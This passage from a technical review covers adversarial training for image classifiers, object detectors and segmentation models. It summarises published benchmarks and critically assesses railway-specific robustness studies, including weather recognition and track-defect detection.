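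Random starts do not remove the problem. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), they only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. With a budget of 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.2% robust accuracy for single-step training with random starts, compared with 30.7% for ten-step training. One remedy, described in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), is to switch to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse begins. With this change, the model recovered several times even without random starts.

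### Why clean accuracy falls

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which robustness necessarily reduces clean accuracy. In a version with convenient numbers, a model predicts a label y, which is +1 or −1, from 101 features, or measured quantities. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the 100 weak features varies randomly around 0.2 × y with a standard deviation of 1, so a single weak feature predicts y barely better than guessing.

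Averaging the 100 weak features keeps the mean at 0.2 × y but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√100 = 0.1. The mean is now two standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature does.

Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.4. Shifting all the weak features against the label moves their mean from 0.2 × y to −0.2 × y, so their average is correct only 2.3% of the time. The same shift moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.6 or from −1 to −0.6, without changing its sign.

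| Features the model uses | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 100 weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| All 101 in the best linear combination | 99.2% | about 6% |
| The strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

Ordinary training favours combining all 101 features, whereas adversarial training favours the strong feature alone because, as in the logistic regression case, the budget of 0.4 exceeds the weak features' mean of 0.2. The robust model loses about four points of clean accuracy because it ignores the weak features, which are useful but easy to manipulate.

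More training data cannot remove this trade-off, because the trade-off is inherent in the classification task. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a model with a clean error rate of d has a robust accuracy of at most d × p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the strong feature indicates the correct label. With p = 0.95, a model that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

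The proof assumes that the strong feature is imperfect, since a model could otherwise use it alone without losing accuracy. It also assumes that the budget is at least twice the weak features' mean. With a budget of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the weak features' average would still be correct 84% of the time. Finally, the proof assumes that no other feature is both accurate and hard to manipulate.

Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training images are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found a clear gain on small samples of handwritten digits and weaker gains on photographs. With more data, the gain turned into a loss. Railway image collections are small, but the gains on photographs were too weak to give good reason to expect better clean accuracy on railway images.

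### Is the loss avoidable?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in real image collections. They found that pictures from different classes lie well apart in the benchmarks they examined. They proved that this gap allows a model to be both accurate and robust, provided its output changes only slowly near each picture. In their view, current training methods either fail to produce this slow change or generalise badly to new pictures. Combining robust training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved generalisation in their experiments.

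Their finding weakens one theoretical argument for the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues had supported that argument with an example in which two classes alternate in stripes exactly ε wide. The most accurate classifier there makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but an attacker can change its answer on every one. The example does not apply if real classes are further apart than an attacker can move an input within the budget.

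The classes may not always be so far apart in a railway picture. For example, a person in dark clothing at night might differ from the background by at most 16 brightness steps in any pixel. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker could then turn the picture with the person and the same picture without the person into the same intermediate picture. No model could label both correctly, so no training method can avoid the trade-off for such faint objects at that budget.

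Another objection is that a robust classifier may exist but be hard to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of artificial problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learning algorithm can easily reach perfect clean accuracy. Under its "No Free Robustness" theorem, we still cannot assume that an algorithm can learn the robust classifier from data. Human vision shows that a classifier can be accurate and largely unaffected by small changes, but not that a network can learn this from a few thousand labelled pictures. Tsipras and colleagues add that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore the fragile features that machines use.

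The models may also be too simple. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) credits Preetum Nakkiran with proposing that robust classification needs a more complex model than ordinary classification. Experiments with larger networks, described below, partly support him. These arguments leave open whether the loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs is necessary, but developers who use current methods should expect it.

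### Robust overfitting

Long training seldom harms performance on new pictures in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it does considerable harm in adversarial training. The loss on altered training pictures keeps falling, while robust accuracy on new pictures peaks and then declines. This decline is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse in single-step training, and it also affects PGD training and TRADES.

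On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the researchers first reduced the size of the weight updates, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5% with a budget of 4/255.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the model from its peak. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the published TRADES result on CIFAR-10, scoring 56.8% against 56.6%. Much of the apparent progress since plain PGD training had therefore come from stopping at a better time. Changing the network's size did not prevent the decline, and weight penalties and common ways of varying the training images did no better than early stopping.

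Developers have to find the peak by attacking a set of pictures that they use for neither training nor the final test. In the comparison above, Rice and colleagues chose the peak on the test pictures, which tends to make the result slightly too high. Keeping a separate set is difficult with a small railway collection, because it leaves fewer pictures for training or testing.

Newer methods have reduced the problem. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with a method called ReBAT had a robust accuracy of 50.72% at its best and 50.70% at the end of training, measured under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. In the same experiments, raising the perturbation budget to 10/255 partway through training improved the best model's robust accuracy at 8/255 by only 0.2 points and reduced its clean accuracy from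 82.1% to 77.6%.

### Larger networks and more data

A robust classifier has to give the same answer under every permitted change to a picture, so it needs a more complicated boundary between classes. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks could not learn such a boundary. When trained against PGD, these networks gave every picture the same label, although they were accurate after ordinary training.

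A larger network also did better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Their small network reached 81.7% clean and 50.6% robust accuracy at 1/λ = 5, while a much larger one reached 84.9% and 56.6% at the similar setting of 6. On a train, however, the onboard computer must process each picture quickly enough, which limits the size of the network.

Extra pictures help even without labels. The right-hand term of the TRADES loss compares two outputs without using the correct answer, so developers can compute it for unlabelled pictures. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels the extra pictures for the robust one. Rice and colleagues found that unlabelled data was the only addition that could improve on early stopping, although the results varied greatly from epoch to epoch.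 *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) also credits unlabelled data with improving the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

This could suit railways, where a camera in the cab can record many hours of video but labelling it is expensive. The automatic labels would contain the mistakes of the model that produced them, and the RAIL-BENCH baselines miss many signals.

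### The best classification scores in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. An attacker could therefore change the answer for about one in five of the pictures the model had classified correctly. None of the CIFAR-10 models in the survey is newer than 2024.

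Adversarial training has improved greatly since the early methods. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives RobustBench scores of 43.21% for Wong and colleagues' single-step model from 2020 and 70.69% for a model from 2023, both at 8/255.

Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary models of exactly the same design, where published figures were available. The accuracies in the table are averages over all models in each test, while the last column covers only models that had an exact match. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

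| Test and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The loss of accuracy is greater with 100 classes than with ten at the same budget, so a result on a few broad classes may understate the loss for a system that must tell apart many similar signs or signals. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from an older training recipe, although a newer one gives better results, so the true loss there is probably greater than 8.5 points.

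Some models lose much less clean accuracy than the average. Among CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, MixedNUTS had the highest clean accuracy. It reached about 95.2% by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models had an average clean accuracy of 77.9%, about 13 points below the best ordinary model.

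## Training object detectors and scene segmentation models

Object detectors and segmentation models can make more kinds of errors than classifiers, so developers who train them on adversarial examples must first decide which errors the training attack should be designed to cause.

### Three losses and one altered picture

In the typical detector that Winter and colleagues describe, three losses depend on the same altered picture x + δ:

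L_cls = −Σᵢ log pᵢ(x + δ)

L_loc = Σᵢ Σⱼ S(bᵢⱼ − b̂ᵢⱼ(x + δ))

L_obj = −Σₖ [oₖ log ôₖ(x + δ) + (1 − oₖ) log(1 − ôₖ(x + δ))]

In the classification loss, pᵢ is the probability the detector assigns to the correct class of object i. In the localisation loss, b and b̂ are the true and predicted boxes, and j runs over the two centre coordinates, the width and the height. The function S(z) equals z²/2 for errors smaller than 1 and |z| − 1/2 for larger ones. In the objectness loss, k runs over all candidate boxes, including those on empty background. The value oₖ is 1 if the box contains an object and 0 otherwise, and ôₖ is the detector's estimate.

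The simplest form of adversarial training puts the sum of these losses into the min-max objective from the previous section:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} (L_cls + L_loc + L_obj) ]

An attacker does not have to raise all three. YOLOv3, a widely used detector, multiplies objectness by class probability to get the confidence of a box. If both are 0.9, the confidence is 0.81. An attack that lowers only the objectness to 0.3 reduces the confidence to 0.27, and with a threshold of 0.5 the person disappears from the output, although the label and the box are still correct. Training only on pictures that cause wrong labels may therefore leave the detector vulnerable to this attack.

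The classification and localisation losses include only boxes matched to real objects. An attack that makes the detector report obstacles on an empty track therefore has to raise the objectness loss, which also covers boxes without objects. Some detectors, such as SSD, have no objectness loss and treat background as one more class.

### Choosing the loss for the training attack

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, Zhang and Wang (2019) found that attacks on SSD's classification loss also made the boxes less accurate, and attacks on its localisation loss also caused wrong labels, because both outputs depend on the same underlying network. However, the gradients of the two losses differed in size and often in direction.

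Suppose that for one pixel the classification gradient is +3 and the localisation gradient is −2. The sum is +1, so an attack on the total loss brightens the pixel, which raises the classification loss but lowers the localisation loss. An attacker who wanted to shift the boxes would darken it. Zhang and Wang therefore computed two attacks for each training picture:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
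2. Take one FGSM step that raises the classification loss.
3. From the same starting point, take one FGSM step that raises the localisation loss.
4. Compute the total loss for both altered pictures, and train on the one with the higher total.

CWAT, a method from 2021, weights the losses by class so that common objects do not dominate the attack. That problem would also arise on a railway, where a picture may contain many poles and only one person. The survey *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024) describes a faster method that computes a single change to attack all the objects in a picture.

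Li, Chen and Hu (2023) compared these refinements under stronger attacks in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* and found that they made little difference. They used PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, and a budget of 8/255, and recomputed every attack against each defended detector. The table gives AP@50 for Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them.

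| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, summed loss | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Adversarial, Zhang and Wang's method | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| Adversarial, class-weighted | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |

Adversarial training helped against all three attacks but lowered scores on clean pictures by more than 20 points. Zhang and Wang's remedy for conflicting gradients did no better here than adding the losses, though the conflict they found may be real.

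A defence called AARD did much worse. Its developers had reported an AP@50 of 41.5 under a classification attack, but Li and colleagues measured 0.7 on the developers' released model with the same attack budget. The only change was the step size. Earlier tests had used PGD steps as large as the whole budget, whereas Li and colleagues used 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each. AARD relies on a component that distinguishes altered pictures from clean ones, and the attack evaded it by taking several small steps.

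### The CEA List benchmark

In a February 2026 benchmark, Winter and colleagues at the French research institute CEA List compared existing attacks to find which work best for adversarial training. They first ran four attacks on seven detectors (YOLOv3, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, FCOS, DETR and DINO), then adversarially trained two of them, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Both were already trained on COCO, and the researchers fine-tuned them on altered images from PASCAL VOC 2007 and tested them on that dataset's test set. All the images are everyday photographs, so the scores do not measure performance on railway or road scenes.

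| Attack | Intended error | Largest change per value, on the 255-step scale | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSFD | Any error, by distorting the detector's internal features | 7 | 44 s |
| EBAD | Wrong labels | 10, 30 or 50, depending on the setting | 17 s |
| CAA at ε = 30 | Wrong labels, using the objects' context | 56 on average | 84 s |
| PhantomSponges | Invented objects | 90 on average | One pattern for all pictures |

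The ε in CAA limits each step rather than the total change, so the total can exceed 30. EBAD at ε = 50 visibly distorts the picture. Winter and colleagues included such strong changes because they expected them to make detectors more robust.

Two scores besides mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 separate the kinds of error. Average precision with all classes merged into one measures how well the detector finds objects, regardless of their labels. The second score is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. On the undefended YOLOv3, EBAD at ε = 50 lowered the merged-class score only from 79.6 to 64.0, but cut the share of correctly labelled objects from 85.8% to 41.7%. OSFD lowered the merged-class score to 5.2, which makes it far more dangerous than EBAD for a train that must brake for anything on the track.

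The next table gives the mAP of YOLOv3 after each kind of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | OSFD | EBAD, ε = 50 | CAA, ε = 30 | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 | 6.0 | 63.7 |
| Clean pictures | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 63.9 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 27.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 73.0 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 60.6 | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 64.7 |
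| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD at ε = 50 | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 69.6 | 67.4 |

Training on OSFD raised mAP under that attack from 6.6 to 69.1 and lowered mAP on clean pictures by only 2.3 points. Training on EBAD lowered clean mAP by 7.1 points and gave an mAP of 49.4 under OSFD. Training on the mixture kept almost all of the protection against OSFD and gave an mAP under EBAD 11.3 points higher than training on OSFD alone.

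Faster R-CNN showed the same pattern. Its mAP was 33.7 under OSFD after training on EBAD alone, and 51.5 under EBAD after training on OSFD alone. Training on a mixture of the two raised these scores to 65.8 and 62.1. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to the attacks' different aims, since OSFD disturbs both location and label while EBAD disturbs mainly the label. A mixture of OSFD and CAA only partly supports this explanation. CAA is also a labelling attack, but this mixture improved YOLOv3's score against EBAD by about five points, less than half the gain from the OSFD and EBAD mixture. The match between training and test attacks probably matters too.

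### Training sets with only some altered pictures

Winter and colleagues also replaced part of the altered training set with clean pictures. In this table, all the altered training pictures come from OSFD, and each detector is tested on OSFD pictures computed on a detector of the same type.

| Share of altered pictures | YOLOv3, clean | YOLOv3, OSFD | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
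| 0% | 75.8 | 8.3 | 80.4 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 74.1 | 64.1 | 77.8 | 58.0 |
| 50% | 71.8 | 66.0 | 76.6 | 63.3 |
| 75% | 72.8 | 67.8 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| 100% | 73.5 | 69.1 | 74.5 | 67.4 |

They conclude that it is better to train only on altered pictures, because adding clean ones improves clean accuracy only slightly and greatly reduces robustness. When they reduced the share of CAA pictures from 100% to 25%, YOLOv3 gained two points on clean pictures but lost 30 under OSFD.

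When OSFD was the training attack, altering a quarter of the pictures already gave most of the protection, and Faster R-CNN's score on clean pictures was 3.3 points higher than with a fully altered set. A railway developer who considers deliberate attacks rare might reasonably prefer to alter only a quarter. YOLOv3's clean scores do not follow a steady trend, so differences of about a point may be chance.

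### Fixed attacks and recomputed attacks

Unlike the min-max procedure, the benchmark uses only one altered version of each picture in a training set, so the pictures stay the same while the weights change. Altering them again in every epoch would take too long. At 44 seconds per image, running OSFD once on the 1,500 RAIL-BENCH training images would take about 18 hours, and repeating it for 20 epochs would take about 15 days on the same graphics card.

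The attacked test pictures also seem to have been computed once and not recomputed for the defended detectors. Winter and colleagues write that they tested the defended detectors on the same set of attacks as the undefended ones, and they do not mention recomputing them. The YOLOv3 trained on EBAD at ε = 50 also has a higher mAP on pictures altered by EBAD at ε = 10 (70.0) than on clean pictures (68.7), which should seldom happen if the attack is computed against the defended weights.

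The linear model from earlier shows how fixed test pictures can make a detector look robust. The original attack lowered the score by 1.18, from +1 to −0.18. Suppose fine-tuning reverses the sign of a quarter of the weights and leaves their sizes and the clean score unchanged. The old attack then pushes a quarter of the inputs the wrong way, so it lowers the score by only half as much, to +0.41, and the model still detects the person. But a new attack computed for the fine-tuned model would lower the score to −0.18 again, so the model is as vulnerable as before.

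Real detectors show a similar effect. Winter and colleagues tested an older attack, TOG, on two implementations of YOLOv3. It reduced the mAP of one from 78.72 to 1.88, but that of the other only from 75.84 to 59.47. Fine-tuning on clean pictures, without any defence, raised YOLOv3's score against EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this gain to the closer match between training and test photographs, but an attack that no longer fits the changed weights would produce the same result.

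Li and colleagues' results suggest how large the overstatement could be. Their best Faster R-CNN models scored about 32 under a recomputed classification attack with a budget of 8/255. In the CEA List benchmark, a Faster R-CNN trained on OSFD scored 67.4 under OSFD, whose largest change is 7/255. Both teams used the same VOC test set and an IoU threshold of 0.5, but their training data and attacks differed, so recomputation may not account for the whole gap. The benchmark is useful for comparing training mixtures against known pictures, but an mAP of 68.9 should not be expected against an attacker who has the defended detector's weights.

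### Robust backbones

Most detectors have a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a head, which turns them into boxes and labels. Developers usually train the backbone on ImageNet first and then fine-tune the whole detector. Earlier defences added adversarial examples only during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues started from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet.

With summed-loss training on VOC, the robust backbone raised Faster R-CNN's AP@50 from 58.5 to 69.7 on clean images and from 19.0 to 32.2 under the classification attack. Training ten times longer without a robust backbone did not close the gap. The benefit depended on fine-tuning the backbone slowly. The detector scored 32.2 under attack at a tenth of the normal learning rate but 21.2 at the full rate, presumably because fine-tuning overwrote the robust features.

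Fine-tuning used the "free" training described in the previous section. Ten-step PGD training took about ten times as long and gave almost the same result, 32.4. Adversarial ImageNet training takes three to four times as much computation as ordinary pretraining, but developers can download backbones that are already trained. This is attractive for railways, which have small labelled collections, because the robustness comes from other people's data. However, features learned from everyday photographs may not work equally well on track and signals.

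The same comparison on COCO used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and three detectors: Faster R-CNN, the single-stage FCOS, and DN-DETR, which has a transformer head. Each table cell gives AP@50 on clean images, then under a classification attack.

| Backbone and training | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training throughout | 62.2 / 0.1 | 60.9 / 1.4 | 61.9 / 0.2 |
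| Ordinary ResNet-50, adversarial fine-tuning | 41.2 / 18.6 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 44.8 / 18.4 |
| Robust ResNet-50, adversarial fine-tuning | 49.3 / 25.5 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 49.1 / 27.7 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-T, adversarial fine-tuning | 55.4 / 32.4 | 53.8 / 31.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

The three heads are very different, but their scores under attack are close in every row. The choice of backbone matters more. ConvNeXt-T, which is newer than ResNet-50 and similar in size, had a robust accuracy of 48.8% on ImageNet, compared with 36.4% for ResNet-50. All three detectors were also more robust with ConvNeXt-T.

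Li and colleagues then moved computation from the detector's head to its backbone. Giving Faster R-CNN a deeper ConvNeXt backbone and a narrower head raised AP@50 from 55.4 to 56.5 on clean images and from 32.4 to 33.3 under attack. The detector also ran slightly faster, so these small gains add no processing time on board.

AP@50 understates the damage to box positions. Faster R-CNN with the robust ResNet-50 scored an AP@50 of 40.5 under the localisation attack and 25.5 under the classification attack. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, the scores were 17.0 and 15.1, so the two attacks did almost equal harm. Because exact positions matter so much on a railway, developers should also test at strict thresholds.

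The detectors still performed worst on small objects. With the robust ResNet-50, the three detectors' AP for small objects (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95) was 12.5 to 16.4 on clean images and 5.3 to 6.4 under the classification attack. Their AP for large objects under attack was 22.2 to 26.7. The attacks mainly caused missed objects and false detections in the background. Robust training therefore helps least with distant people and signals, which fast trains most need to detect.

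### Transformer detectors

As described earlier, attacks computed on other detectors did little harm to DINO. But when attackers had the weights of DN-DETR, a related design, they cut its AP@50 from 61.9 to 0.2 if it had not been adversarially trained. This DN-DETR had a convolutional backbone, whereas the DINO in the CEA List tests had a Swin transformer backbone, so the result does not establish how DINO would perform under the same kind of attack. It does show that a transformer head alone does not protect a detector.

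Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer more easily between detectors that share a backbone but have different heads than between detectors with different backbones. The CEA List results are consistent with this. OSFD lowered DINO's mAP by 40.2% when computed on Mask R-CNN, which, like DINO, had a Swin backbone, but by 15.4% when computed on Faster R-CNN and 27.3% on YOLOv3. An operator who builds a detector on a public backbone therefore gives attackers a useful substitute on which to compute attacks, even if the rest of the design stays secret.

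AFOG, a 2025 attack designed for transformer detectors, reduced DETR's mAP from 80.3 to 13.23 with pixel changes of up to 30/255. The attack first resizes the image, and when Winter and colleagues resized the altered images back to their original dimensions, the mAP recovered to 66.56. But resizing is not a reliable defence, because an attacker who knows about it can account for it when computing the changes.

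### Segmentation models

A segmentation model usually has a single loss, averaged over all N pixels:

L_seg = −(1/N) Σₙ log pₙ(x + δ)

Here pₙ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class of pixel n. The formula looks like the classifier's loss, but the averaging creates two difficulties.

An attack that maximises the average cross-entropy loss can keep raising the loss at pixels the model already misclassifies. Lowering the correct class's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 at one such pixel adds 4.6 to the summed loss but doesn't change the label. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.4 at another pixel adds only 0.8, although it may change the label from "rail" to "grass". The attack can then reduce mIoU by less than the perturbation budget allows, so testing with it can overstate the model's robustness.

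The other difficulty is that small objects hardly affect the average loss per pixel. With the illustrative camera, a person at the depot train's braking distance of 88 metres fits into a box of about 28 × 99 pixels, or 0.14% of a 1,920 × 1,080 picture. Even a loss of 5 at every pixel in the box would raise the average by only 0.007. Adversarial training on the unweighted average therefore puts very little weight on recognising that person. Developers can give the track area a higher weight in both the attack and the training.

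Free-space segmentation, which marks where a vehicle can go, is similar to checking that a track is clear. An, Sevastopoulos and Makedon (2024) give an early, small-scale example in *Enhancing Robustness of Indoor Robotic Navigation with Free-Space Segmentation Models Against Adversarial Attacks*. They trained models on 1,628 pictures that a robot took in university buildings, and attacked the models using PGD with a limit of 0.01, or about 2.5/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. SegFormer, a transformer model, had an mIoU of 0.881 on clean pictures and 0.787 under attack. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.835.

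An and colleagues raised it further, to 0.865, with an extra loss that penalises differences between the network's internal features for the clean and the altered picture. The weight of this loss must be chosen carefully, because performance dropped sharply at a weight of 10. They do not give the defended models' scores on clean pictures, so it is unknown how the defence affects performance on them. For railways, the kinds of error matter more than the exact scores. The attack sometimes extended the predicted free space into walls and obstacles, and even the best model mistook thin chair legs for free floor.

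Li and colleagues tested a harder task, panoptic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel and also separates individual objects. Their attack reduced an undefended model's panoptic quality to 1.5 out of 100, whereas an earlier team's attack on the same model had left it at 12.3, so the earlier robustness results were probably too high. With a robust backbone and adversarial training, the model reached 20.6 on COCO photographs under their attack with a budget of 4/255. The defended model still drew accurate outlines around what it found, scoring 72.6 on that part of the measure, but it missed or mislabelled most of the scene, scoring only 26.1 for recognising objects and regions.

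## Measured results on railway images

At least six published studies test attacks on recognition models using railway or tram images, and at least two of them try adversarial training as a defence. Neither of these two studies' abstracts reports robust accuracy or mentions a new attack on the defended model, so the reported gains are weak evidence.

### Weather and light around high-speed trains

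Hou, An and colleagues (2019), in *High-speed rail operating environment recognition based on neural network and adversarial training*, trained neural networks to recognise the conditions around a high-speed train. The networks were accurate on ordinary test pictures, but the basic iterative method (BIM), the multi-step gradient attack described earlier, easily misled them. The researchers then retrained the networks on a set of adversarial images they had built. The abstract reports that this improved security without reducing accuracy on the original test pictures, but it gives no figures for either result. It also omits the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps.

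Two members of that team later co-wrote *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks on High-speed Rail Operating Environment Recognition* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2022), which describes the data for this task. The dataset has 30,000 colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, taken from surveillance video of high-speed rail operations in Jinan and Chongqing. Its six classes are foggy day, sunny day, rainy day, clear night, rainy night and tunnel.

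With such broad classes, it is plausible that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy only slightly. A tunnel and a foggy morning differ across the whole picture, so a model can use features that small changes cannot reverse. But a weak training attack could also have left clean accuracy intact, as in Wong and colleagues' single-step experiments. Telling which explanation is right would require knowing the attack budget and testing the model against a new attack.

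The clean accuracy may be inflated. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so if some went into the training set and others into the test set, the model was partly tested on images almost the same as those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues do not describe how they divided the frames. The task is also much easier than obstacle detection, because the correct label stays the same whether or not someone is standing on the track.

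Gao and colleagues attacked a model for this task with an improved version of DeepTRE, a tool that looks for a small number of pixels whose alteration changes the label. The search has four steps:

1. Brighten one pixel by half the full brightness range, or to the maximum if that is closer, and record the score for the correct class. Repeat this for every pixel.
2. Sort the changes by how much they lower that score.
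3. Apply them together, starting with the most harmful, until the label changes.
4. Undo the changes one at a time, and restore only those without which the label would be correct again.

DeepTRE found an adversarial example for 1,792 of the 6,000 test pictures, an attack success rate of 29.87%. These examples altered an average of 579 pixels, or about 1.2% of the picture. In one case, altering 21 pixels changed the classification from "clear night" to "rainy night".

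| True class | Pictures successfully attacked |
|---|---|
| Sunny day | 98 |
| Foggy day | 199 |
| Rainy day | 0 |
| Clear night | 532 |
| Rainy night | 411 |
| Tunnel | 552 |

The three dark classes account for 83% of the successes. This may be partly because the attack only brightens pixels, by at most 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A black pixel can rise by the full 0.5, but a pixel at 0.8 can rise by only 0.2.

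The zero for rainy days does not show that the model is robust in rain either. DeepTRE found no way to change the model's label for one rainy-day picture, but an older tool, DLV, changed it by altering 4,172 pixels. DeepTRE could alter up to 50,000 of the picture's 50,176 pixels, so its search missed a successful change well within its limit.

It is unclear whether Gao and colleagues attacked the original model or the one that Hou and colleagues had retrained. If it was the original, 29.87% measures vulnerability before any defence. If it was the retrained model, training against BIM, which makes small changes to nearly every pixel, had left it open to DeepTRE, which makes large changes to a few. In either case, the figure does not measure the benefit of the retraining, because the study has no second model for comparison.

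The search took ten minutes per picture on average. At that rate, the whole test set would take about 1,000 hours on one graphics card, which makes DeepTRE impractical for generating training pictures.

### Defects in the track

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Rail Detection via Frequency Domain Denoising*, Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested two defences on images of track defects. The first combines adversarial training with a wavelet transform, which separates an image's coarse structure from its fine detail. The software can then suppress the fine detail, where much of an adversarial perturbation often lies.

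If two neighbouring pixels have brightness 100 and 104, their average is 102. An attack that adds 4 to the first and subtracts 4 from the second leaves the average unchanged, so denoising that keeps only the average removes the attack. An attacker who knows about the denoising can instead add 4 to both pixels, which raises the average to 106, so the change survives. Denoising can also remove real detail, which is a particular concern here because a fine crack may be only a pixel or two wide.

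Cui and colleagues report that this defence improved accuracy by 62.1% and mAP@50 by 62.8%, outperforming either the wavelet transform or adversarial training alone. The abstract does not name the attack or its budget, or mention an adaptive attack, which would be recomputed with the denoising in place. It is also unclear whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. If the mAP@50 under attack had been 30, a relative gain of 62.8% would raise it to 48.8, while a gain of 62.8 points would raise it to 92.8.

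The second defence uses distillation, in which one model learns partly by imitating the outputs of another. Cui and colleagues introduced adversarial examples gradually and trained on the detection and distillation losses together. They report gains of 13.0% in accuracy, 13.5% in recall, 20.0% in mAP@50 and 28.0% in mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. They call the result an optimal balance between precision and robustness, but the abstract has no score on clean images, so readers cannot judge that balance from it.

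Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *High Robust Track Surface Defect Detection Method Based on Computer Vision Technique*, retrained a YOLOv5 detector on metro track images with simulated natural disturbances, which raised its mAP@50 on disturbed images by 30.98%. This is not adversarial training, because the disturbances were not designed to mislead the model. Testing a detector retrained this way and an adversarially trained one under the same attack would show how much of the protection depends on adversarial examples.

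*Robustness Evaluation of Rail Track Detection Models Under Natural and Adversarial Disturbances* (Cui, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed figures for railway images, but it measures only vulnerability. The researchers simulated rain, snow, fog and similar disturbances, then combined them with two black-box attacks of their own, StrRS and DAG-NES. The table gives the average fall in each score.

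| Score | Disturbances and StrRS | Disturbances and DAG-NES |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.34% | 38.72% |
| Recall | 90.18% | 61.90% |
| mAP@50 | 87.20% | 54.43% |
| mAP, IoU 0.50 to 0.95 | 88.81% | 62.96% |

These falls are almost certainly relative, because a fall of 88.81 points on the strictest score would need a starting value of at least 88.81, which would be extraordinarily high for a detector. If so, a detector that originally found 90 of 100 objects would find about 9 with StrRS and about 34 with DAG-NES.

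Each figure combines the effects of the attack and the simulated weather. If both attacks were tested with the same disturbances, the difference between the columns comes from the attacks. The detector kept about 13% of its mAP@50 with StrRS and 46% with DAG-NES, so testing with DAG-NES alone would have made it look much more robust.

This experiment did not include a defended model, so the 87.20% fall cannot show how much adversarial training would help. Measuring that requires at least four scores, with the ordinary model and the adversarially trained model each tested on clean images and under an attack computed against that model. The abstracts of the two railway defence studies do not include all four.

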